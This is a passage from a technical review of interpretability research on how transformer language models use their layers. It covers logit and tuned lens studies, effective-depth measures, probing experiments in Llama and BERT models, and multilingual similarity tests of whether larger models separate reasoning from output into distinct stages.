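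Training can move the switch further than size does. Three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model have identical architectures, but their ratios on GSM8K are 0.43 for a version specialised in mathematics, 0.61 for one trained to imitate the long written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and 0.75 for the ordinary instruction-following one. Across the four sizes in the table, the ratio ranges only from 0.69 to 0.75. A stable ratio in one family is therefore weak evidence that size has no effect, because differences in training could easily hide a modest one.

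Hu and colleagues tried two other definitions of effective depth, both based on the logit lens. The first uses KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and places the effective depth where the divergence between a layer's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum. The second places it where more than 30% of the layer's five most likely tokens are also among the final five. Both put the change much nearer the output. On GSM8K, the instruction-following models had 2 to 6 layers left by the first measure and 1 to 4 by the second, and the deeper models did not consistently have more. By these measures, the last part of the computation takes a roughly fixed number of layers.

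These definitions are less stable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the KL measure gives a ratio of 0.07 on GSM8K, 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.89 on AIME24. The model can hardly have finished its work by the second of its 28 layers on GSM8K's school maths but only by the 25th on AIME24's contest problems, so the measure must have responded to something else. With that caution, the measures can be reconciled if models of any size settle on the next token in the last few layers, while the longer stretch of reinforcement before that grows with depth.

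### Why extra layers take smaller steps

Deeper models perform better, even if they only stretch a familiar pattern. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open base models and found that depth predicted performance even after they accounted for width. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer an explanation. They distinguish three ways in which a model could use its depth:

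- **Composition:** each layer builds something more abstract out of the results below it. Simple inputs should need fewer layers, and models of different depths should match at the same layer number.
- **Smooth refinement:** the layers follow a continuous path in small steps, so neighbouring layers should push the stream in similar directions.
- **Averaging:** many layers attempt much the same correction, each with its own errors, and the errors partly cancel out. Neighbouring layers need not push in similar directions.

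To tell these possibilities apart, Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream. In the 24-layer Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turn it by nearly 90 degrees and a typical middle layer by about 26. Almost all tokens follow this pattern. Under composition, some tokens should stop changing early, but only 0.4% do, and the ones Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents, not especially easy words. Across the Pythia sizes, the average angle in the middle layers is roughly proportional to 1/depth, while the first and last layers keep their large angles. Liu and colleagues favour averaging over smooth refinement because neighbouring middle layers push the stream in nearly unrelated directions.

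They also estimated how much depth contributes to a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. They fitted this equation to 203 training runs from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of model size:

loss = a / width^α + b / depth^β + c / data^γ + minimum loss

The fitted value of β was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when Liu and colleagues excluded the first and last layers from the depth count. Averaging predicts 1. The average of many independent errors shrinks with the square root of their number, and near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, so this part of the loss should halve when depth doubles. Smooth refinement predicts 3 once training is complete. In small networks that they trained to imitate a 128-layer network, β approached 3 when that network changed its activations smoothly and stayed near 1 when it did not.

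The fit supports averaging but doesn't prove it. Even the smoothly refining networks had a β near 1 before training converged. Chinchilla's deeper models also tend to be wider, so the contributions of depth and width are hard to separate. Liu and colleagues accept that another mechanism could produce the same exponent.

Liu and colleagues allow for stages alongside averaging, through a weaker kind of composition in which layers form groups with different functions and average their errors within each group. In their example, Pythia-12B is given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". One group of layers retrieves what the model knows about the Space Needle, and a later group uses that knowledge to produce "Seattle". Once a model has more layers than distinct functions to perform, additional layers enlarge every group in proportion. This would explain both the diagonal in the linear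 maps and the stable ratio in the Qwen2.5 models, and it is compatible with distinct stages at every size.

### Evidence that layers build on one another

Other researchers have found computation that proceeds in steps. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes experiments in which early layers identify an intermediate answer and later layers use it. For example, to name the capital of the country where a certain tower stands, a model would first have to identify the country. These findings are consistent with the flat depth scores, because a model could use the same set of layers whether a question has two steps or four. Pruning experiments also suggest that later layers do more than refine probabilities. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning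 and generating text, while shallow layers matter most for retrieval and for the probability a model assigns to a given text.

But this ability to reason without writing down the steps can be very limited. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models trained on up to a trillion tokens read three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them. They then had to give a birth year straight away. Models that could almost always recall a year stated directly did not reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing when they had to link two statements. The exception was the transformers with 8 billion parameters, which reached about 50%, but only when the prompt contained no other text. If a model can't link two steps internally, there is no reason to expect it to use more of its depth on problems with more steps.

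The most direct challenge to the flat depth scores comes from Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* They gave models short family stories that state two to ten relationships, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth," and had them complete a sentence with one word for how two of the people are related. In the smaller models, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens at the same layer regardless of story length. In several of the larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

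Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues missed this because they averaged over many answer tokens and defined difficulty loosely. Averaging over the answer may also have hidden it in the MATH and MQuAKE tests. Depth alone can't explain the difference between large and small models here, because Qwen2.5-7B has the same 28 layers as the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Ability is a more likely explanation, because the small models mostly got the stories wrong, and a model can't reach the correct answer early on easy problems if it can't solve them at all.

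The effect was clearer after Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on these stories. The answers to longer stories then appeared in later layers, especially in the larger models. When training changed only the attention weights, the answers did not appear later for longer stories, but the models did use more layers to move information between tokens. The fully retrained models lost their general ability to produce language, which suggests that a general-purpose model may be unable to give more layers to reasoning because other tasks require those layers.

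Similarly, when Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation used more of the depth. The effect was stronger in models that didn't also have to learn to predict the questions. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the same kind of problems changed little. These conclusions come from inspecting a few examples by eye, but they show that standard transformers can learn to use depth in this way, so the architecture doesn't strictly limit large pretrained models to using a fixed amount.

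Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how far layers depend on each other. If h is the stream entering layer i, and g is what a layer adds to it, then the dependence of the next layer, j, on layer i is:

dependence = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

The dependence of layer j on layer i is the change in layer j's addition caused by running layer i first. Kim and Lim divide the size of this change by the size of layer j's addition, and extend the method to sets of up to six neighbouring layers by subtracting whatever smaller sets explain. In all seven models they studied, the dependence grew during training, and removing it did more damage than removing a random vector of the same size. For sets of three layers in Pythia 6.9B, removing it multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 809, compared with 2 for the random vector. In Amber, another 7-billion-parameter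 model, the figures were only 1.8 and 1.05.

So the layers depend on each other, which they would not do under pure averaging. But the results don't show that this dependence grows with scale. For pairs of neighbouring layers, the final value was 0.69 in the Pythia model with 16 layers, 0.58 to 0.62 in those with 24, and 0.54 to 0.55 in those with 32. We would expect this fall if deeper models take smaller steps. The values for sets of five and six layers don't follow this pattern.

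### Stretching depends on the design

Most of the models above share the plain residual stream described at the start. Wang, Huang and colleagues (*DepthBench*, 2026) tested how much this design matters by training models with about 400 million parameters, making the deeper ones narrower to keep the total constant. In the standard design, going from 16 to 32 layers raised the loss slightly, from 2.759 to 2.782. Fahim and Karim (*The Depth Delusion*, 2026) found a similar result at about 7 billion parameters, where a 64-layer model did worse than a wider 32-layer model, although they trained each only once.

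Two other designs in *DepthBench* did gain from depth. Hyper-connections give the model several parallel residual streams that it learns to mix, and loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699. With full attention residuals, each layer selects which earlier layers' outputs to read, and loss fell from 2.751 to 2.718. Wang and colleagues also applied the layer-skipping measure of Csordás and colleagues to the last three quarters of each 32-layer model. One layer strongly affected another (a value above 0.45) in about 1% of pairs in the standard design, 7% with hyper-connections and 16% with attention residuals. Weak interaction between late layers is therefore a feature of the usual residual stream, not an inevitable result of depth. Large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 have begun to use related designs, but the modified versions that Wang and colleagues tested did best at intermediate depths.

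The training procedure also affects effective depth. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), two models that ran the same blocks of layers with the same training compute had effective depths of 20 and 24 by a KL-based measure. The paper also hypothesizes that the wasted share of depth grows with scale. If so, the ratio that Hu and colleagues found to be stable up to 64 layers should fall in deeper models.

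### Sharpness and consistency

The evidence on property (a), sharp boundaries between stages, is mostly indirect. Hu and colleagues measured where the switch from erasing to strengthening occurs but not how many layers it takes, so a model that switches over 3 layers could have the same ratio as one that switches over 20. The diagonal in the linear maps is consistent with stages that stretch evenly, in which case the boundaries would be no sharper in deeper models. But nobody has directly measured what share of the depth the transition takes up across models in one family.

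The first and last layers may be an exception. If the first layer does its own job whatever the depth, the boundary after it takes up a smaller share of a deeper model and is sharper by that measure. This gives Ng's claim modest support, since the share would shrink even if the boundary stayed the same and the model only had more layers above it.

The evidence for property (e), the same organisation across cases, is stronger when the cases are model sizes. Layers at the same relative depth correspond in the one pair of models that Csordás and colleagues mapped, and the switch comes at a similar fraction of the depth in four sizes of Qwen2.5. These results suggest that the organisation stays much the same as models grow, not that it becomes more consistent, and Qwen3-32B is an exception even within its own family. Across inputs, consistency may decline with size. If the larger models in the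 family-story experiment do use fewer layers for easy problems, their organisation varies more between inputs than that of small models, because they are better at the task.

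## When does the answer become readable inside small and large models?

Hu and colleagues' logit-lens measures placed the end of the computation a few layers before the output in models of every depth, but their main measure placed it at a roughly fixed fraction of the model's depth. The logit lens may cause part of this disagreement because it misses any prediction that the model has not yet converted to the output format.

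### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020). If h is the residual stream for one token after some layer, then:

prediction at that layer = softmax(W × norm(h))

The norm step rescales the vector, as the model does just before its output. W is the output matrix, or unembedding. It has one row per vocabulary token, so multiplying by it gives every token a score, or logit. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With only two candidates, scoring 3 and 1, the probabilities would be 88% and 12%. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's real prediction.

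nostalgebraist tried this on the largest GPT-2, which has a width of 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. One of the texts was the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3, which calls that model "autoregressive". GPT-2 receives this word in pieces, and after "GPT-3, an aut" it has to supply "oregressive". At an intermediate layer, multiplying the 1,600 numbers by W gives the highest score to "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", a word from biology. Later layers change the top guess to "oregressive". A little further on, after "model with 175", the top guess goes from "million" to a comma and never reaches the correct "billion". Most predictions took a similar course, from nonsense or a loose guess to a better one, and uncertainty had usually fallen a long way by the middle layers.

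Repetition was an exception. One text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later began it again. GPT-2 correctly repeated "plasma", but the word ranked low until the very last layers. Barez and colleagues also note that predictions that continue a repeated pattern may converge only in the last few layers.

Nostalgebraist inferred from the usual pattern that GPT-2 converts its input into a rough prediction almost at once and spends the remaining layers refining it. On that view, the model has no separate format for reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of Ng's picture. But the same post notes a weakness in the method. A model could rotate its vectors between layers without losing information, and the output matrix would then produce nonsense at the intermediate layers.

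### The tuned lens

In practice, the logit lens extracts little from the GPT-Neo models, and Nora Belrose and colleagues found other failures when they developed a replacement in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. On a sample text, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT, its top prediction was often the input token. The method works reasonably well on GPT-2 XL but fails on the somewhat larger GPT-Neo, so an answer that becomes readable only in late layers can reflect the model's family rather than its size.

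The tuned lens first learns a correction for each layer:

prediction at that layer = softmax(W × norm(A × h + b))

The matrix A can rotate and stretch the vector, and b shifts it. Suppose the output matrix treats the first of two numbers as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "Rome", but a middle layer stores them in the opposite order. If that layer holds (0, 4), the logit lens gives Rome a probability of 98%, leaving out the norm step. A correction that swaps the two numbers gives (4, 0), so Paris gets 98% instead.

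Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to make each layer's prediction match the model's final prediction, right or wrong, and left the model unchanged. Using the correct next token as the target instead could have trained the lens to extract information the model never uses. In the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B, a related model with 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer. Its results also varied less between separately trained models, so some of the differences the logit lens shows between models come from the method.

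A correction learned for one layer of Pythia 12B usually works on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy, and does worse on layers whose activations have a different overall shape. So the format mostly changes gradually. It changes abruptly at layer 4, where two dimensions with very large values appear and dominate the statistics. Once Belrose and colleagues removed them, the remaining drift was smooth.

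### Two explanations for a late answer

Suppose the logit lens first shows the right answer in the last 5 of a model's 40 layers. One explanation, which fits Ng's view, is that the middle layers represent the facts and intermediate results the problem requires, and the answer doesn't exist as a candidate for the next token until the output stage produces it. Another is that the answer was already present at layer 20, but in coordinates the output matrix can't read, and the later layers only converted it. In that case, the answer's late appearance wouldn't be evidence that the model separates reasoning from output.

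A tuned lens alone can't show whether a layer already holds the answer or only material from which later layers compute it. If the lens predicts "Paris" from layer 20, the layer may contain only signs that the text is about France, which make "Paris" a good guess. A stronger test is to change the residual stream at layer 20 along the directions the lens uses and see whether the model's output changes to match. If it does, the answer was already there and later layers were using it. If no linear correction can recover the answer, but replacing the whole vector with one from another prompt changes the output, later layers probably still have to compute the answer from what layer 20 holds. This result would need follow-up, because layer 20 could also hold the answer in a nonlinear code.

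Belrose and colleagues carried out part of this test. They identified the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens and removed them from the model's activations. Those directions also had a disproportionate influence on the model's output, so the lens picks up more than incidental correlations.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) had a model judge whether a text was positive or negative and copied its whole activation vector at one layer. They then used this to replace the vector at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still replied with A, B, C or D after an early replacement, but replied "positive" or "negative" after a late one. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, this change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above every other token.

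In Llama 3 8B the two did not match. On the sentiment task, the tuned lens kept "neutral" among its top guesses even though "neutral" wasn't an allowed answer, so the strict criterion made the options seem to appear later than they did. The experiment also shows only when the model has fixed the set of possible answers, which can happen long before it selects one. For example, a model can narrow its answer to A to D long before choosing B. Swapping activations between two multiple-choice questions with different answers would come closer to locating that choice.

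*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more specific version of the same idea. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, it finds an earlier phase centred on context and a later one centred on prediction. In the later phase, the angles between activation vectors increasingly reflect how similar the resulting predictions are, while the lengths of the vectors carry other information about the token and its context. If this is right, changing only the angles in the later phase should alter the output, while doing so in the earlier phase should have little effect. Making these changes would therefore test causally whether reasoning is separate from output.

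### How the settling point moves with size

The layer at which a prediction settles depends heavily on what the model is predicting. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to record the average layer at which the model's eventual choice first became its top guess. Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B both have 32 layers, and in both this happened at around layer 5 for determiners such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For facts whose answer has three tokens, the first token became Pythia's top guess at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12, because the start of a name makes the rest much easier to predict.

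Many early guesses are common words. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed roughly 80% of these early guesses. A tuned lens might favour common words because they appeared so often in its training data. To check, Gupta and colleagues trained another lens in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual weight, and "the" was still the second most frequent guess in the early layers.

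Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of size. Three of the four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the smaller fourth model, GPT-2 XL, comes from another family and has more layers. The analysis of facts also includes only prompts that the model answered correctly. For the first token of three-token facts, there were 98 such prompts for GPT-2 XL and 320 to 409 for the others, so GPT-2 XL was probably tested on easier facts. A larger model could look slower only because its prompts included harder facts.

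Curth and colleagues summarise earlier work with the logit lens, which found that accuracy peaks at intermediate layers and then declines when a prompt contains misleading examples. The right answer can therefore first become readable at a different layer from the one where the final prediction settles.

The best comparison of sizes comes from Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. They trained tuned lenses in the same way for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer they took the directions that the learned correction changes most, and measured how far these overlap with those of the next layer. The overlap rises over the first layers, stays nearly level through the middle and falls near the output. Lombardo and colleagues placed a boundary at each of the two bends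 and compared the number of layers in each phase across models:

| Phase | Layers gained per extra layer of depth, Qwen2.5 | The same, OLMo2 | How often the logit lens gives the model's final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.11 | 0.26 | about 1% |
| Middle | 0.89 | 0.62 | 3–10% |
| Last | 0.00 | 0.11 | 30–50% |

Most of the extra layers in deeper models go to the middle phase, about nine-tenths in Qwen2.5 and about six-tenths in OLMo2. The last phase keeps the same number of layers in Qwen2.5 and grows only slightly in OLMo2. A 6-layer last phase, for example, begins at 79% of the depth of a 28-layer model and at 91% of the depth of a 64-layer one. Predictions become readable with the logit lens at a greater relative depth in deeper models, but at about the same number of layers before the output.

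This is close to what Ng's view predicts, with input and output stages that stay the same size and a middle that grows, though in OLMo2 the first phase grows too. It is consistent with the logit-lens measures of Hu and colleagues, who also studied Qwen2.5 models. Layers apparently start to reinforce a prediction well before they convert it into the output format.

But many predictions are already readable in the middle phase. With the tuned lens, the model's final choice is the top guess at about 20% of positions after the first layer, 35% by the end of the first phase and about 56% in the middle phase, while the logit lens still shows almost nothing. So both explanations for late answers are partly right. Some predictions are present early, in coordinates the logit lens doesn't read, and many others form gradually over the middle layers. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the extra layers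 mainly choose between candidates. That may be true of ordinary text, where many tokens are as predictable as "the", but it may not describe what the same layers do on a hard problem.

The boundary near the output also needs some caution, because the stream there is close to its final format. The learned correction is therefore small and its strongest directions are harder to estimate, which could by itself reduce the overlap between layers. But the logit lens also suddenly improves there, and the layers' additions to the stream become up to ten times larger, which both support a real change. Lombardo and colleagues made no causal interventions, so it remains open whether the three phases do the separate jobs the paper assigns to them.

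### Is closer alignment with the output cleaner?

A direct claim about scale comes from Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*. Within any layer, the vectors for some pieces of text lie close together and others far apart. Xu's measure, Subspace PGA, tests whether this pattern of distances agrees with the readout subspace, the set of directions through which the output matrix reads the stream. Some agreement would arise by chance, so Xu compares it with the agreement for random subspaces of the same size:

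z = (agreement with the readout subspace − average for random subspaces) / standard deviation for random subspaces

A score of 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative score means less agreement than chance. Across seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families, the highest scores at intermediate layers ranged from 9 to 24. The distances in those layers are therefore strongly related to prediction, even where the logit lens may show little.

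Models with a width of 1,024 or less progressively lost the alignment in their late layers during training, although their predictions kept improving. Models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it throughout. Depth can't explain the difference, because the 410-million-parameter Pythia model has 24 layers and lost the alignment, while the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 and kept it. But no Pythia model has a width between 1,024 and 2,048, so the change with width might be gradual.

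Xu traces the loss to a capacity trade-off, in which a few dominant directions in the smaller models move away from those that the output matrix uses. Even one such direction can greatly affect distances. If two vectors differ by 1 in a direction that matters for the output and by 10 in one that doesn't, the squared distance between them is 1 + 100 = 101, and the direction that matters accounts for only about 1% of it. Removing the dominant directions restored the alignment, so the structure needed for prediction was still present but masked by them. The results of Lombardo and colleagues contain a related sign of limited capacity. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with a width of 1,536, is the only model whose activations spread over somewhat fewer directions in the middle phase.

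Whether the larger models are cleaner in this respect depends on the layer. Late layers prepare the output, so distances there should reflect the prediction, and large directions that serve some other purpose look like interference. The wider models therefore do better on property (b), little interference between stages, which Ng's remark about space would explain. In the middle layers, however, close alignment between distances and predictions is evidence against a clean division. If reasoning had its own format, alignment should be low in the middle layers and rise towards the output, more steeply in larger models. Xu found strong alignment at intermediate layers, which suggests that prediction shapes the representation well before the output stage.

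Xu's later work also casts doubt on distance as a measure. In November 2026 Xu replaced the preprint with a paper under a new title, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, whose main text leaves out the scale result. It examines the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are plausible, and a tiny change in the difference between their scores can change which word the model predicts. In all ten models tested, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, changes along these directions moved the scores less than random changes of equal length but altered the prediction several times as much. The experiment covers only the final state of the stream. If something similar holds in earlier layers, two layers could have much the same distances and still lead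 to different predictions, and a measure such as Subspace PGA would not detect the difference.

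## Do larger models handle different kinds of information at more separate depths?

The logit lens and the tuned lens show how a model's prediction develops across its layers. A model also has to represent what it has read, such as a word's part of speech or how two objects are related. If larger models divide this work more cleanly, each kind of information should be readable in a smaller share of the layers, with less overlap between the layers for different kinds.

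### Probing layer by layer

Researchers run texts with known properties through a model and record the activations at each layer. For each layer, they train a separate probe to predict a property from the activations, then test it on held-out texts. Accuracy typically rises and falls across layers, and researchers often take the layer with the highest accuracy as the place where the model handles that property. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a strong form of this reasoning assumes that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it.

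In the classic study, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used eight labelling tasks to test whether the layers of BERT, an older Google model trained to fill in missing words, follow the same order as earlier language software. That software often worked as a pipeline. It labelled parts of speech, then analysed the grammar, then worked out who did what to whom and which expressions refer to the same thing.

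Information about a word can be spread over several layers, so they let each probe read a weighted average of all of them. The probe learns the weights w, which add up to 1, and these give an average layer for the task:

centre of gravity = 0 × w₀ + 1 × w₁ + 2 × w₂ + … + L × w_L

A probe that relied equally on layers 4 and 10 would have a centre of gravity of 7. The second measure was how much the score improved with each added layer, using a series of probes that each had access to one more layer than the last, starting from the bottom.

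Both measures gave the traditional order, from parts of speech through phrases and grammatical links to semantic roles and finally coreference. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over nearly the whole network. But the two measures gave different depths. In the 24-layer BERT, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, but the probes put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suspect that simple cues are enough to resolve many easy cases in early layers, while hard cases need later ones. A single peak may therefore not show the full range of layers involved.

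The order also holds only on average. In a sentence saying that a baseball player "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first identified Toronto as a city, then as a team once later layers represented it as the thing being smoked. Here the model used information from a late step of the pipeline to correct the result of an earlier one.

Tenney and colleagues also compared 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. The order was much the same in both, with each task at about the same relative depth, which they called a "stretching effect". So the proportional pattern that Csordás and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 had already appeared in a much older kind of model. Later work made the stages look less distinct. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but information about parts of speech was spread over more layers than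 its peak suggested. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) compared 12-layer models of the same size, so size can't explain why they differed in where they localized linguistic knowledge.

### From single items to analogies in two Llama models

Modern models need tests that go beyond grammar. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, probed two of Meta's models, Llama 3.2 3B with 28 layers and Llama 3.3 70B with 80. The tests use very short texts and increase in abstraction:

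- **Single items:** the model reads a text such as "An apple", and 20 probes predict whether the object has features that people commonly list, such as being edible. The test covers 300 objects.
- **Two-item relations:** one test predicts how likely people think it is to find an object in a scene, such as a tractor on a farm, across 342 combinations. Another predicts whether the two words in a pair such as "church" and "organ" are related. A third predicts whether an animal would eat a food.
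- **Four-item analogies:** the probe separates valid analogies, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", from invalid ones. In the hard version, only the last two words change places, so both halves still contain related words and only a comparison between them reveals the error.

The 3-billion-parameter model largely fits the expected order, with each kind of information peaking somewhat deeper than the one before:

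| Information | Peak in the 28-layer model | Share of depth | Peaks in the 80-layer model | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single items | layers 2–7 | 7–25% | no range given | |
| Two-item relations | layers 8–12 | 29–43% | layers 12–16 and 25–33 | 15–20% and 31–41% |
| Four-item analogies | layers 10–15 | 36–54% | layers 12–16 and 25–33 | 15–20% and 31–41% |

The difference in depth between relations and analogies is small, and their ranges overlap. Depth also reflects how far back in the text the information is, not only how abstract it is. When Bogdan added about 100 words of unrelated filler after each text and probed the last word, the original information was still readable, but its peaks moved to deeper layers. Even a simple fact about an apple then appeared late in the model.

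The 80-layer model doesn't follow this order. Information about relations and analogies rises, falls and rises again across its layers, which never happened in the smaller model. The two peaks are clearest in what the attention and MLP parts add to the residual stream. Between the peaks, the layers mostly add something else. The stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so the dip doesn't mean the relation is lost. For texts followed by filler, the information becomes more readable during this dip and peaks at about layers 33 to 35, close to the second peak for the short texts.

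Bogdan offers two tentative explanations. The large model might have two overlapping hierarchies, one for the current phrase and another that builds on it to represent the wider context. Or it might first compute a relation locally and then revise it using that context. The positions of the two peaks fit either explanation. The second peak is at about the relative depth where the small model represents relations, as expected if the small model's pattern were stretched across the large model's layers. The first peak is at a much earlier relative depth, but its layer numbers are close to the small model's.

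The larger model represents relations in two places, and analogies peak in the same two places, which does not fit easily with a simple trend towards cleaner stages. On Ng's view, we would expect a single stretch of layers for relations and perhaps a separate one for analogies. The larger model could still have sharp boundaries, since two distinct stages might require the same kind of information. But a probe for that information would no longer identify a single stage, and the stages would no longer run from less to more abstract.

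### Do neighbouring layers take turns?

Bogdan also noticed that attention layers in the second half of the large model alternate between adding a lot of readable information about a relation and adding little. Bogdan measures this through the change in probe accuracy from each layer to the next. In the 80-layer model, the correlation between successive changes averages −0.33, so a rise tends to be followed by a fall. The abstract describes the alternation as unique to the large model, but the average correlation reported in the results section is even stronger for the small model, at −0.41.

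These negative correlations are weak evidence of coordination in either model. Suppose the true accuracy is the same at every layer and each measurement contains independent random error. If one layer's measured accuracy is too high, accuracy appears to rise at that layer and fall at the next. This alone produces a correlation of −0.5 between successive changes, and none between changes further apart. Bogdan's correlations for changes two to four layers apart are indeed close to zero.

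In the large model, unlike the small one, the same layers tend to score high or low in different tests. The average correlation between tests is 0.31 in the large model and 0.06 in the small one, where independent errors would give about zero. So some attention layers in the large model seem to add more of this sort of information than their neighbours do. This is a kind of specialisation, but it divides the work between alternate layers rather than into stages. Averaging the results over groups of ten layers would hide this division.

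The study compares one model of each size, and the large one had also been post-trained because Meta released no base version of Llama 3.3. The second peak and the more consistent zigzag may therefore not be effects of size.

### Why probes can favour wider models

The large model gave higher accuracy than the small one on the harder tests, including the food test and the hard analogies, and similar accuracy on the easier ones. It probably represents difficult relations better. But its vectors are also longer, with 8,192 numbers per token against 3,072, and a probe can benefit from the extra width even if the model doesn't represent the property better.

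One reason is memorisation. With more dimensions than training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones. Testing on new examples exposes this if they really are new. Bogdan's word pairs appear in both orders, "church and organ" and "organ and church", and the paper doesn't report keeping both orders in the same set when dividing the texts into training and test sets. If they were separated, a probe that had memorised one order could label the other correctly.

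Width can also help a probe with examples that are entirely new, as the food test illustrates. Imagine a layer that represents only two facts, with a = 1 for a plant-eater and −1 for a meat-eater, and f = 1 for a plant and −1 for meat. The animal eats the food when a and f are equal. No linear probe can read this from the two numbers, because it would need a high score for both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and a low one for the two mixed cases. Now add a neuron h that equals 1 when both numbers are 1 and 0 otherwise. The probe can compute:

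score = 4h − a − f

The score is 2 in both cases where the animal eats the food and 0 in the other two. The model may use neuron h for an unrelated purpose and never compute what the animal eats. The probe does that last step. A wider model has more neurons that might happen to be useful like this, so its probes can solve more tasks whose answers the model doesn't represent.

Control tasks address the memorisation problem by training a second probe on random labels. Each word has one label, say 1 for "apple" and 0 for "church", and keeps it in both the training and test texts. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised the words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. Suppose a small model scores 80% on the real task and 60% on the control, and a large one scores 88% and 74%. The large model scores 8 points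 higher on the real task, but its selectivity is 14 points, compared with 20 for the small model.

Bogdan reports no control task. A control task of this kind would help most with the reversed pairs and least with the single items, where each object has just one text, so labels memorised in training are useless on the test set. Control tasks also do little to correct for neuron h, which helps a probe with new examples of a real rule. To correct for it, a study could reduce the activations of all models to the same number of dimensions before probing, or run the same probe on an untrained model of equal width. The positions of the peaks are more reliable than their heights, because every layer in a model has the same width.

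### Separating meaning from language

Languages offer another way to compare depths, since two sentences can have the same meaning and hardly a word in common. Ng's multilingual test, in which middle layers grouped sentences by meaning and the outer ones by language, used eight languages from English to Hindi and eight topics from photosynthesis to soup. That makes 64 sentences and 2,016 pairs. For Qwen3.5-27B, the average cosine similarities are:

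| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different language | 224 | 0.902 |
| Same language, different meaning | 224 | 0.891 |
| Different in both | 1,568 | 0.829 |

*Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* presents these as averages after centring, but another of Ng's posts gives the same numbers as averages before centring, which is almost certainly correct. Centring subtracts the mean of all 64 vectors from each of them to remove what all the sentences have in common, so the centred vectors add up to zero. If they are of roughly equal length, their average similarity over all pairs must be about −1/63, or −0.016, but the pairs in the table average 0.844.

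Sentences that share neither language nor topic still have a similarity of 0.829, presumably because of what all the vectors have in common. This leaves only 0.171 for everything else. Sharing a meaning adds 0.073, or 43% of what is left, and sharing a language adds 0.062, or 36%. On these averages, meaning raises similarity only slightly more than language does.

The pattern is clearer layer by layer than in the whole-model averages, with meaning ahead from about layer 10 to layer 45. The other three models, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B, have a similar middle phase. Plotting the sentences along the two directions in which they differ most gave the same grouping.

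A further test used 12 formulas, such as those for kinetic energy and compound interest, each written in English, as Python code with single-letter variables, and in LaTeX, a typesetting system for mathematics. The separation is weaker in this test. The form of the text dominates until about layer 25, and the topic is only slightly ahead between about layers 27 and 33. The two are then close until form dominates again around layer 52. If the middle of the model worked in a format independent of how the text is written, we would expect the topic to have a longer and clearer lead.

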